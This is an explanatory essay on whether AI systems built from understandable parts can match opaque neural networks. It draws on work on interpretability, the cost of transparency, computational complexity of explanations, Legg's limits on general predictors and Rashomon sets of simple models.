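# Can AI systems built from understood parts compete with opaque learned ones?

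## What it means for an AI system to be legible, and what it would have to match

A legible AI system is one whose makers can say what each part represents and why the whole behaves as it does. Most ordinary software is legible, at least to the people who maintain it, because somebody wrote each line for a reason and another programmer can usually work out what it was. The strongest AI systems of 2026 are opaque learned systems called neural networks. These are large assemblies of simple arithmetic units, and an automatic training process set the numbers inside them. Their makers know how they ran the training and can measure what the result does, but cannot explain part by part how it works.

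People have long disputed whether AI has to be opaque to be as capable as it is now. The dispute is confusing because "understanding" a system and "competing" with one can each mean several things.

### One spam filter, built two ways

A programmer who wants to separate junk mail from real mail can read a few hundred junk messages, look for regularities and write them down as rules. The phrase "claim your prize" might add three points to a message's score, a sender outside the address book one point, and more than two links another, with anything that scores four or more going to the junk folder. This is a small example of symbolic AI, which works by explicit rules and statements in a formal language. Symbolic AI dominated the field from the 1950s into the 1980s, and its larger systems held thousands of rules and facts and a procedure for deriving new statements from old ones. If the filter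 junks a letter from the bank, the programmer can look up which rules fired and change one. But the rules are hard to keep up to date, because when spammers start to write "pr1ze", somebody has to add a rule for that, and the list grows.

The other way is gradient training. The programmer collects, say, 100,000 messages that people have labelled as junk or not, and turns each into a row of numbers, such as a count for every word. The programmer also chooses how many units the network has and how many layers they form. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. The last unit outputs a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the message is junk. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless.

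Training then repeats one loop. The computer runs a batch of messages through the network and compares the outputs with the labels. A formula turns the mismatch into a single number, the loss, which is lower when the predictions are better. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label, so that a junk message with an output of 0.9 contributes about 0.1 to the loss and one with an output of 0.1 contributes 2.3. Calculus then supplies, for every parameter *w*, the slope of the loss *L*: how fast *L* would rise if *w* went up slightly. The list of all these slopes is the gradient. Each parameter moves a small step against its own slope,

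*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*,

where *η* is the step size. With a slope of 0.5 and a step size of 0.01, the weight drops by 0.005. After many thousands of rounds the network sorts mail well, often including messages unlike any the programmer had in mind. The programmer chose the data, the shape and the loss, and never wrote a rule about prizes. Large language models come out of the same loop, with the next word or word fragment of a text in place of the junk label.

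A system can learn from data and still be legible. A spam filter with a single unit has one learned weight per word, so anyone can inspect it and see that "prize" adds 2.1 to the score and "invoice" subtracts 0.8. If a thousand more units sit between the words and the output, each weight leads to or from a unit that nobody has named and that often has no single meaning. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, an article in the online journal Transformer Circuits Thread, describes the hope of reading a network like a computer program and a main obstacle to doing so, which is that each neuron contributes to several features of the computation at once, in ways that depend on the context.

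### Procedure, parts and single decisions

Someone who wants to understand the trained filter might be asking about the training procedure, the parts of the finished filter, or why one particular message went to the junk folder. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called models "interpretable" without defining the word, and distinguished three senses of transparency that correspond fairly well to these questions.

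Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure. For a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, one can prove that training will settle on a unique solution, even for data that nobody has seen yet. Deep networks have no such guarantee, although their training usually works. The hand-written filter isn't algorithmically transparent either, because a person worked out its rules by reading e-mail, and Lipton points out that humans are not transparent in any of the three senses.

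A model is decomposable when each of its parts, meaning every input, parameter and calculation, has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a medical decision tree might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". But in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or weak immunity, so a reader who takes the weight at face value may draw the wrong conclusion even though it is easy to read.

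In the strictest sense, a legible model is simulatable, meaning that a person could take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Lipton notes that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the computation needed for one prediction. For example, in a balanced decision tree with a million leaves, a person can follow any single prediction through about twenty yes-or-no questions, but nobody can hold all the leaves in mind and say how the tree behaves in general.

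So no type of model is legible by nature. Lipton argued that a long enough rule list or a deep enough tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network, and that to match deep networks, linear models often need inputs so heavily processed that people can no longer make sense of them. We can't expect a system with broad abilities to be fully simulatable, because a person can work through only a small system by hand. Legibility as defined above is closer to decomposability, but it also requires that the explanations of the parts add up to an explanation of the whole.

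### Built in, or added afterwards

All three of Lipton's senses are about how the model itself works. Lipton contrasted them with post-hoc explanations, which people produce after training and which may not show how the model works. For instance, a saliency map highlights the pixels that most influenced an image classifier's output, but the map can change a great deal when one pixel moves. Other researchers have trained a second model to describe a game-playing program's strategy in words. It learned to reproduce what human players had said about their own play, so its descriptions can be plausible without being true of the program. Such methods are attractive because they leave the original model, and therefore its performance, unchanged.

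*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys designs with built-in transparency and proposes a test for identifying them. Transparency is built in when the readable components lie on the path of the computation, so that changing one directly changes the output. The rule-based spam filter passes because deleting its rule about prizes changes which messages reach the inbox. The neural filter would still fail if a second program were attached to write "this looked like a lottery scam" under each junked message, because deleting that program would not change which messages are junked. Some mixed designs send most information through human-readable concepts and let the rest flow through an unlabelled side channel to keep performance up. The survey counts these as built-in designs that have given up some of their fidelity.

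### Equal ability at a tolerable cost

A legible system competes with an opaque one if it has equal ability at a tolerable cost. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) calls a system competitive in performance if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, in cost if it is no more expensive to build or run, and in date if it arrives no later, or not much later. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) similarly distinguishes training competitiveness, which is roughly whether a developer could afford to produce the system, from performance competitiveness, which is roughly whether it would then be good enough. Date is the easiest to forget. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, the first system past some threshold improves very rapidly, and a project with a system twice as capable at half the price loses because it needs another 100 days.

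The transparency tax is what a developer gives up by requiring a system to be legible. The phrase adapts "alignment tax", which the LessWrong entry *alignment tax* uses for the developer time, extra compute or lost performance that comes with making an AI system do what people intend. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) gives two ways to measure the lost performance. The first is the drop in score on some task, from the unaligned model's *Z* to the aligned model's *Z′*. The second is the extra computing the aligned model needs to reach *Z*. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one, it needs twice the computing, so the tax is 100%.

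Both measures also apply to legibility. Suppose the neural spam filter reaches 99% accuracy after 10 hours of computing, while a legible filter reaches 97% in the same time and needs 400 hours to reach 99%. The tax is then two percentage points at equal compute, or a factor of 40 in compute at equal performance.

A small gap in performance can correspond to a large gap in compute, because returns to compute diminish. Suppose that loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, a slow decline common in language models, and that a legible design's loss is 10% higher than its opaque rival's at every amount of compute. The legible design then needs 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, times as much compute to match its rival. If its loss is 30% higher, it needs 1.3²⁰, or about 190, times as much. If the legible design stops improving before it reaches its rival's level, no amount of compute closes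 the gap, and the difference can be measured only in performance.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI with nearly all their weights at zero, so that a person could trace the remaining connections. These models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, in training and in use, as ordinary networks of comparable capability. This ratio excludes people's working time, which Leike counts separately as a development tax and which is large for anything experts write by hand.

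How large a performance tax is tolerable depends on the use. Leike thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive for a company selling access to a language model, since customers can easily switch. A laboratory that runs AI systems internally for safety research might accept a much larger tax. If that work would otherwise cost 1% of the budget for developing the next model, a 1,000% tax would raise it to 11%.

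A legible system would have to match the frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model released in November 2026, lists a score of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The previous version, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%, so the standard is rising quickly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in testing the model put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. Frontier models still fall short on some work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the daily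 work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. Their breadth is what a legible rival would find hard to match, since many readable programs beat people at one narrow task, but a frontier model does all of the above with one set of weights.

### Why the question matters, and the main answers

AI safety researchers care about legibility because tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to try. A network can have a low loss and good test scores and still behave badly elsewhere, and an account of its parts would provide a second line of evidence. In a small demonstration, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues found the mechanism by which one of their models tracked how deeply a list in computer code was nested. The mechanism averaged a signal over all the preceding text, so they predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the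 model close the brackets wrongly. The prediction was correct, and the same method also worked on ordinary networks of similar ability. Checks of this kind would be very valuable for a powerful system, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, spent years on an approach that might provide them.

Researchers disagree about whether such a system could compete. Many hold that legible designs cannot keep up, because general methods that exploit growing compute have repeatedly overtaken methods that rely on hand-built knowledge, a pattern the computer scientist Richard Sutton named the bitter lesson. Others answer that legibility often doesn't reduce performance, at least on problems such as credit scoring, where the inputs are already meaningful quantities, and Gao, Meng and colleagues are similarly optimistic about large language models. A third view is that legible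 systems could keep up given enough time, and that neural networks won because they worked sooner. The most recent view is that learned systems can now build legible ones, since a model that writes good code can write a program that people can read.

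## Whether systems made of symbols are really easier to understand

Designs for AI built from understood parts mostly rely on symbols, such as written rules, logical statements, and diagrams of cause and effect. These look far easier to read than a table of weights, partly because programmers choose English words as names. The computer doesn't use the meanings of those words when it runs the program.

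### Suggestive names

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* that the names programmers choose can make a program seem to understand more than it does. One of his targets was the semantic network, a diagram in which labelled links join labelled concepts. To record that happiness is a state of mind, a programmer would join the symbols HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND with an IS-A link. *Truly Part of You* quotes McDermott's test for such programs, which is to replace key names with machine-generated ones and see whether the programmer still admires the system. IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073) looks much less impressive, although the program does exactly what it did before. *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes another of his examples, a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 and then trying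 to convince somebody that it understands anything.

If the programmer renames everything, the line becomes G1071(G1072, G1073), and nobody can tell that it concerns happiness, because the happiness network has hardly any structure apart from its names. Some programs are easier to understand without their names. If someone scrambles every name in a sorting routine, a competent programmer can still work out from its structure that it sorts, because the steps compare items and swap those in the wrong order.

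John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, applied much the same test to more respectable models in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022). He started with a causal diagram of the kind Judea Pearl uses. In it, the season influences whether it rains and whether the sprinkler runs, rain or the sprinkler can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. Once someone has attached probabilities to the diagram's arrows, a computer can calculate the probability that it rained if the sidewalk is wet and the sprinkler was off. All of this agrees with common sense, and the model seems perfectly clear.

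However, the arithmetic doesn't depend on the words. The same mathematics could describe a person's sleep: season influences room temperature and exercise, which both influence sleep quality, and sleep quality influences the next day's productivity. If somebody replaced the labels on the nodes with random strings, the computer would still produce the same numbers, but a reader would have no idea what they described.

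Wentworth accepted that matching nodes to the world isn't the job of a causal diagram, but argued that this matching is what interpretability is about. When researchers find a neuron that responds reliably to trees, they have learned what it stands for. If a diagram has a node labelled "tree", somebody still has to do the same work to check that the node's value varies with actual trees. Wentworth suggested we may be lucky that neural networks are winning, since nobody is tempted to think they know what an unlabelled unit means.

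The argument matters most for large models. A person can write a five-node diagram and mean something definite by each node. In the discussion under his post, Wentworth said that logical and probabilistic models can solve any problem that deep learning can, if only because a neural network can be written out in logic. But he said that no person could code the whole structure by hand. An algorithm would have to generate most of it from data. Nobody would have chosen what the new nodes stand for, and a billion of them would be too many to name afterwards.

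### Where the labels come from

The hand-built sprinkler model has an advantage that Wentworth's renaming hides. Alex Khripin, one of the commenters, pointed out that labels in a classical system usually have simple origins. "Season" comes from a calendar, and "sprinkler" comes from a sensor on the valve. Anyone who doubts a label can check its source. Training tends to improve accuracy at the expense of these simple links. A network might usefully learn to overrule the valve sensor when other signals suggest that it is faulty, but it is then hard to predict when the network will do so.

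Khripin also imagined a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels, whose programmer can predict that it will miss bare trees in winter. The reply was that such a detector isn't interpretable as a tree detector, because anyone who trusts the word "tree" will eventually be misled. This is a fair criticism of the label, but the programmer still knows what the detector responds to and where it will fail, which is most of what legibility requires. Someone who labels a learned node "tree" after a quick look knows neither of these things about the node.

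Other replies accepted Wentworth's point but disputed how far it applies. Steven Byrnes, also an alignment researcher, thought the title of Wentworth's post too strong. Suppose a neural network needs *N* unlabelled parameters to solve a problem and a probabilistic program needs *M*. If *M* is 5 and *N* is 5,000, the program is obviously easier to understand. If *M* is a trillion and *N* a quadrillion, nobody understands either, even though the program is a thousand times smaller. *M* also might not be much smaller than *N* on hard problems. Another commenter expected flexible probabilistic models to need about as many parameters as deep learning, except where people understand a process well enough to constrain the model tightly, as in a physics experiment, or where the data are so noisy that a simple model captures all there is to learn.

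Two models of equal size can differ in how they were made. In a modular design, people decide what each piece does and how the pieces fit together, and any training makes a piece better at its assigned job. End-to-end training adjusts all the pieces at once to reduce a single loss, so they take on whatever roles help reduce it. Someone replying to Wentworth argued that modular designs let developers scale further before something goes catastrophically wrong, but conceded that these designs may perform much worse.

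A causal diagram also comes with a known procedure for drawing conclusions from it. If researchers found that a neural network was running a standard inference procedure over some huge diagram, they would count that as great progress, even if they hadn't yet identified what any node represented. Developers who build with such diagrams know the procedure from the start. Wentworth partly accepted this argument, but it seems to deserve more weight than he gave it, because knowing the procedure at least tells a developer what kinds of computation the system can carry out.

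### Large systems that people do understand

The pseudonymous writer gwern wrote in the same discussion that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful. A researcher in probabilistic programming, which expresses statistical models as computer programs, answered with three counterexamples. The Unity game engine simulates a physical world, Pixar's RenderMan computes how light forms an image, and the GLEAMviz simulator models how epidemics spread across the globe. All three are large and useful, and people designed them, understand them and keep improving them, although each may be too complex for any one person to understand.

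These examples contradict gwern's rule as stated. But in all three cases scientists already had a good or at least workable theory of the subject, and programmers spent years turning it into code. Byrnes therefore revised the rule, proposing that a model simple enough to interpret is too simple for general intelligence. A general system would need to know that tyres are usually black, that some people frown on wearing white after Labor Day, and that a certain inequality is worth trying on a certain type of maths problem. It would also need the habits of thought that a great physicist relies on in mathematics, and it isn't clear that anyone could label those in English. Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand, is the best-known attempt to supply even the first kind of knowledge.

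*Research Agenda*, a proposal for building readable models of the world, argues that such a model already exists, because a person's picture of the world is readable to that person's own mind. A critic replied that this is false in most domains, at least for competent and experienced people, who often can't say how they do what they do. The critic has the stronger argument if the aim is to outperform experts, because the system would also have to contain the knowledge that experts can't put into words.

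Even with perfect labels, a model could have too many nodes for one person to read about. If it had a billion nodes and each description took one minute to read, one person would need more than 8,000 working years to read them all. A staff of 8,000 could finish in about a year, but they would then have to combine what they had learned. The earlier exchange about laptops was about whether understanding can be divided among many people in this way.

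*An analytic perspective on AI alignment* (Daniel Filan, 2020) argues that developers should understand an AI system's internal mechanism well enough to tell, before release, whether it is dangerous. Rohin Shah, who created the Alignment Newsletter, replied that despite long training in computer science he didn't understand a laptop at that level. He doubted that any single person could explain how a laptop starts up, all the way down to its logic gates. Yet engineers design laptops so that other people can understand them, good teaching materials exist, and civilisation as a whole knows how they work, none of which is true of neural networks.

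Filan answered that no one person needs to understand a whole laptop. It is enough if the company's engineers between them understand the middle-sized components and how these combine, and if anyone who relies on a component has a good enough model of it, such as that the hardware makes random errors at a low rate. By that standard, laptops are transparent to their makers. Shah then withdrew the example, saying he had meant that understanding a mechanism is hard, not that one person must understand all of it. It is sensible to apply the same standard to legible AI and let a team share the understanding, provided that the parts have clear boundaries.

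The rest of the discussion under *An analytic perspective on AI alignment* was about how to get such parts. Developers could build small neural modules, understand each one, and assemble them into larger modules, as engineers did with computers over decades. Shah agreed that this could work, but thought it would be much less competitive than end-to-end training. Developers could instead train the whole system first and then try to understand it, which Shah compared to studying a laptop that fell out of the sky before anyone had built one. He roughly estimated that researchers had spent ten person-years understanding one image classifier, or $2.5 million at $250,000 a year, while training such a classifier cost about $50, so understanding it was some 50,000 times as expensive as training it. Filan thought later efforts would cost less, since the first ones had taught researchers what to look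 for.

Translating the finished network into symbols might not help much. A commenter quoted Wei Dai's guess that a human-level system of this kind, rewritten as pseudocode, would have so many modules and so many interactions between them that no team could follow it, even though the notation itself would be readable.

### A formal comparison

So far both sides have relied on intuition about what is easy to understand. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) instead studied how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about a model's decisions. They call these post-hoc queries because each is about one decision of a model that is already trained. For a spam filter, one query is how few features of a junked message would have to change for it to reach the inbox. Another is which smallest set of features would have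 sent the message to the junk folder whatever the rest of it contained. A third is how many of the possible messages that share certain features the filter would junk.

Barceló and colleagues compared linear models with a single unit, multilayer neural networks, and a class of decision diagrams that includes decision trees. Every model takes a row of zeros and ones and outputs a zero or a one. For a given query, one type of model counts as more interpretable than another if the query falls into a strictly easier complexity class for the first type than for the second. A query is easy if a computer can always answer it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

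To answer the fewest-changes query for a linear filter that has marked a message as junk, a computer can rank the possible changes by how much each lowers the score, then make them in that order until the message reaches the inbox. For example, a filter might add 2.1 for "prize" and 1.2 for "urgent", subtract 0.8 for "invoice", and mark a message as junk if it scores 1 or more. A message with "prize" and "urgent" scores 3.3. Removing "prize" leaves 1.2, which is still junk, and removing "urgent" as well leaves 0, so the answer is two. Ranking works because each word contributes the same amount regardless of the other words. For a decision tree, a computer can start at the leaves and work up to the root, noting at each branch the fewest changes that would lead to a different verdict.

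In a multilayer network, the effect of one change can depend on all the others. Such networks can imitate any logical circuit. A unit with a weight of −1 and a constant of 1 computes "not", and units almost as simple compute "and". So a network can encode problems that have nothing to do with explanation. For example, a museum might need a guard at one end or the other of every corridor. A network with one input per junction, switched on when a guard stands there, can output 1 exactly when every corridor has its guard. If all the inputs start off, the fewest that must be switched on to get a 1 is the smallest number of guards the museum needs. Finding that number is the vertex cover problem, which Barceló and colleagues used in their proof. It is NP-complete, so a fast general method for it would give fast methods for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

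Their results for four queries were as follows.

| Query about one decision | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that reverse it | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest set of inputs that guarantees it | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does a given set of inputs guarantee it? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
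| How many completions of a partial input give a 1? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Every label except "polynomial time" marks problems that nobody knows how to solve in polynomial time. The class Σ₂ᵖ is one level above NP, coNP contains NP problems with the yes and no answers swapped, and #P contains the counting versions of NP problems. Most of the gaps between networks and the other models exist only if P differs from NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly can't be solved quickly. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. The gap between decision diagrams and networks in the second row depends on the stronger assumption that NP differs from Σ₂ᵖ.

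The table only partly supports the common belief that networks are harder to explain. Finding the shortest sufficient reason is hard even for an ordinary decision tree, although anyone can read off a longer one by following the path to the leaf. Exact counting is no easier for linear models than for networks, though a computer can efficiently approximate the count for linear models and, under standard assumptions, cannot for networks. With a further assumption about a finer set of complexity classes, Barceló and colleagues also showed that, for a restricted type of network, the fewest-changes query is harder with 36 layers than with 6.

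These are worst-case results, and the networks that training produces may be easier to analyse than the museum network. The results also cover only single decisions, not how hard it is to grasp a model's overall behaviour. A different choice of queries could change the ranking, and Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure captures what people mean by understanding. None of the four queries tests Wentworth's worry, since a computer can answer them all without any information about what the inputs stand for.

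The comparison also leaves out how large each kind of model must be to do the same job. To report whether an odd number of 20 switches are on, a decision tree needs a leaf for every setting of the switches, just over a million in all, while a network needs only about 20 hidden units. The tree still counts as the easier model under the theorem, which measures time relative to each model's own size. A person trying to understand one of them might well prefer the network. How easy a model is to understand therefore depends on its size and how its structure came about, as well as on its notation. A symbolic system that learned its own structure at the scale of a frontier model could be about as opaque as the network it replaced.

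## What theory says about simple systems and powerful ones

If systems get harder to understand as they grow, it matters whether a powerful system has to be large. A theorem about prediction shows that a very general predictor must be complex, while work in statistics shows that, on many data sets, some simple model predicts about as well as the best complicated one. These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of problem.

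### Every predictor fails on some simple sequence

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal method for predicting the next item in a sequence. It considers every program that could have produced the items so far and gives more weight to the shorter ones. It quickly learns any sequence that a program can generate, but no computer can carry it out. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg asked whether a method that computers can run might be almost as simple and general.

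In Legg's setting, a sequence is an endless string of 0s and 1s that some program can write out. A predictor is a program that reads the digits so far and always returns a guess at the next one. It learns to predict a sequence if, after some point, it never guesses wrong again. Legg allowed predictors unlimited time and memory. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that writes it, so 010101… has very low complexity. A predictor's complexity is likewise the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses. Switching programming languages changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages.

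One simple predictor guesses whichever binary digit has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie. We can defeat it by running it and always writing the opposite of its guess. It starts by guessing 0, so the first digit is 1. Now 1 is more common, so it guesses 1, and the second digit is 0. That makes a tie, so it guesses 0, and the third digit is 1. The result is the simple alternating sequence 101010…, which the predictor gets wrong every time.

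The programmer could add a rule that if two or more digits have alternated from the start, they will go on alternating. The same trick then produces 1001101010…, where the repeated 0 near the beginning means the new rule never applies again. Another rule could handle that sequence, but each rule makes the program longer, and the trick works on the longer program too. Guessing at random doesn't help either, because the next digit can always be the one the predictor gives the lower probability, so the predictor does no better than a coin toss.

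The sequence that defeats a predictor is about as simple as the predictor itself. A program can generate it by running the predictor and flipping each guess, which adds only a small fixed number of bits, *c*. Now suppose that a predictor *p* can learn every sequence with complexity up to *n*. The sequence that defeats *p* must have complexity greater than *n*, since otherwise *p* would have learned it. But its complexity is at most *K*(*p*) + *c*, where *K*(*p*) is the complexity of *p*. Therefore

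*K*(*p*) > *n* − *c*.

A predictor that can learn every sequence up to a million bits of complexity must itself be about a million bits long.

Legg also showed that a predictor doesn't need to be much longer than that. Some programs of up to *n* bits keep writing digits forever, and the rest stop or get stuck. The predictor stores *h*, the number of programs that keep writing. Before each guess, it runs all the programs side by side until *h* of them have written enough digits. It then finds one whose output matches the sequence so far and copies that program's next digit. For *n* = 1,000, storing *h* takes about 1,021 bits, and the rest of the predictor has a small fixed length. In practice nobody can build it for large *n*, because there is no general procedure for finding *h*.

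### A limit on what anyone can prove

Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Legg found that statements about powerful predictors are among these unprovable truths. Suppose there were a proof that some predictor learns every sequence up to complexity *n*. Someone could then write a program that goes through all proofs in order, stops at the first one of this kind, and prints the predictor that the proof is about. This program is short, because it contains only a fixed part and the number *n*, and even a million takes just 20 bits to write down. But the program would also be a description of the predictor, and no description of such a predictor can be much shorter than *n* bits. For large enough *n* this is a contradiction, so no such proof exists.

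Legg estimated that the limit sets in when *n* is around 1,000 bits, which is about as much information as 125 typed characters. He concluded that beyond some level, very general predictors have to be developed mainly by experiment. The same applies to agents that learn from rewards, since they have to predict the results of their actions.

Legg's theorem is a problem for anyone who hopes to derive a general AI from first principles and prove that it can learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity. But that unprovable claim is very strong, and the makers of a legible system don't need to prove anything so broad. They may want to prove something modest, such as that the system never sends an e-mail without permission, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

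### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is about predictors that must succeed on all sequences up to a certain complexity, including sequences made to defeat them. Some real problems are a little like this. A spammer who tests each message against a filter and sends only those that pass is using a version of Legg's trick. But the weather and the human body don't change in response to a forecast to make it wrong.

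Legg also proved that a simple predictor can learn some extremely complex sequences. If a sequence starts with a billion random digits and then continues with only 0s, a predictor that always guesses 0 will eventually get every digit right. A slightly more complex predictor can learn any repeating pattern, however long and irregular.

Some individual sequences do need one, but Legg showed that any program that generates such a sequence must take at least 2ⁿ steps to reach the *n*th digit, for infinitely many values of *n*. When *n* is 100, 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰ steps, which would take some 40,000 years on a machine that performs a billion billion steps a second. A single short predictor can learn every sequence that takes fewer steps than this. After *n* digits, it runs all programs of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, finds the first one whose output matches the digits so far, and predicts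 that program's next digit. If the processes in the world around us are no harder to compute than these sequences, one simple program could in principle learn to predict all of them.

That program is far too slow to use. After 50 digits, it would need up to about 2¹⁰² steps to make its next guess. Legg noted that the main theorem still holds if complexity includes computing time as well as length, since flipping a digit takes almost no computing time. A general predictor therefore has to be long or slow, and any system that has to answer within seconds will probably be long.

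The theorem applies equally to neural networks and hand-written programs. In Legg's terms, the predictor is the whole learning procedure, and the training data are the early digits of the sequence. The code for gradient training can fit on a few pages, while the weights it produces may fill many gigabytes. Most of a trained network's complexity comes from its data, and a legible system with the same knowledge would have to store that knowledge too.

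### Long and unreadable are different things

Some theorists treat a system's length as a measure of how hard it is to understand. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, counts an explanation as interpretable if its Kolmogorov complexity is below some threshold. Rao proves that an explanation much simpler than the model must disagree with it on some inputs, because if the two always agreed, the explanation's short program would also compute the model, and the model would be simple too. Together with Legg's theorem, this seems to show that people can't fully understand a powerful system.

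But that conclusion depends on treating "interpretable" as meaning "short". A telephone directory has high Kolmogorov complexity, because no short program can reproduce all the numbers, but anyone can say what each line means. Similarly, almost all of the length of Legg's near-optimal predictor is in the number *h*, and a reader of the proof knows exactly what *h* counts. Short programs can also be hard to read. When programmers compete to write the shortest possible code, they produce programs that other programmers can barely follow.

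In *Research Agenda*, alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis gives a reason to think that even a very long model of the world could be readable, as long as no single step in understanding it is too big. People can keep only a few things in mind at once, but they understand biology, economies and large computer programs by breaking them into parts, understanding each part, and then understanding the whole in terms of the parts. A biologist, for example, explains an organ in terms of tissues and a tissue in terms of cells. Ruthenis calls such steps "locally simple", meaning that each one is simple to somebody who already understands the earlier ones.

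People can also work from the whole down to a part. To judge how a recession will affect one company, an analyst doesn't need to work out its effect on every other company. Ruthenis infers from the success of these methods that the world has a layered structure, which any good enough model could use. In that case a powerful system would still be as long as Legg's theorem requires, and reading it would be like learning a huge codebase or a physics textbook. Ruthenis's plan for producing such a model automatically depends on the same idea.

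The weak point is still the claim that people can read their own models of the world. Non-experts too have knowledge they can't put into words. Most people can recognise a friend's face in a crowd but can't write down a procedure for it that a computer could follow. Ruthenis concedes in a footnote that some parts of human knowledge may be accessible only through intuition, but replies that a model as understandable as our own models of the world would be good enough.

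That might be enough for some purposes, but it is weaker than legibility. A person can reason clearly with the idea "my friend is in the crowd" without knowing how the brain arrived at it. The upper layers of human knowledge seem to be locally simple, but the evidence is much poorer for the lowest layers, where the brain turns light and sound into objects and words.

### Many good models for the same data

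Legg's theorem concerns predictors that must learn a huge range of sequences. People who build a model for one job, such as deciding who gets a loan, often find that they have many good models to choose from. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set contains all the models in some class that do almost as well as the best one. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as

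*R* = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f̂*) + *θ* },

where *F* is the class of models, *L* is the loss on the training data, *f̂* is the model with the lowest loss, and *θ* is the loss one is willing to give up. If *L* is the error rate and *θ* is 0.01, the set holds every model within one percentage point of the best.

If this set is large, it probably contains a simple model. Every possible model can be pictured as a point on a map, where the distance between two points measures how differently the models behave. The good models fill certain regions of the map, and the simple models are scattered across all of it. If every good model is within 10 kilometres of a simple one, then any region of good models wide enough to hold a circle with a 10-kilometre radius must contain a simple model. A narrower region may contain none, because the nearest simple model may lie outside it. If five such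 circles fit in a region without overlapping, it contains at least five simple models.

The theorem in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* makes this exact. It assumes that every good model in the complex class has a simple model within some distance *δ*, and that the loss is smooth, so nearby models have similar losses. The Rashomon set then contains at least as many simple models as there are separate balls of radius *δ* that fit inside it.

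The size of the set of good models makes a big difference. In a simplified version of the argument, the simple class is a random sample from 100,000 complex models. If 1% of the complex models are good, a sample of 526 guarantees with 99% probability that the best simple model comes close to the best complex one. If only 0.1% are good, the same guarantee requires a sample of 5,156.

The theorem doesn't prove that simple models are generally good enough, because its first condition is a strong assumption. Shallow decision trees can stand in for somewhat deeper ones, but nobody has shown that every good language model has a readable program that closely approximates it. We also can't directly measure how many models do well on future cases. Semenova and colleagues suggest treating similar accuracy across very different learning methods as an indirect sign that many do. Accuracy is similar in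 this way on many tabular data sets, including a well-known set of credit records.

### Why noise leaves room for simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried to explain why so many tabular datasets have large Rashomon sets in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*. They use "noise" to mean chance in the outcome that a model has to predict. If two borrowers have identical records and one later loses a job and defaults, no model could have predicted the difference from the records alone.

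Noise in the outcomes makes models' error rates more alike. If one model is wrong 5% of the time and another 10%, and chance then reverses a fifth of the outcomes, their error rates rise to 23% and 26%. The gap shrinks from five points to three, so anyone who accepts models within three points of the best would now accept both.

Noise also makes it easier to learn the wrong lesson from a limited number of examples. Semenova, Chen and colleagues describe four steps by which this leads analysts to simpler models. First, noise makes the measured loss more variable. In the example above, the variance of the better model's errors rises from about 0.05 to 0.18. Second, the higher variance widens the gap between performance on the training data and on new cases. Third, the analyst notices this gap when testing the model on data held back from training, and switches to a simpler class of models.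 Fourth, a larger fraction of the models in this simpler class are good, so an even simpler model may do just as well. The researchers proved versions of some steps, such as the fourth for decision trees under certain assumptions, but they say the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets is mostly experimental.

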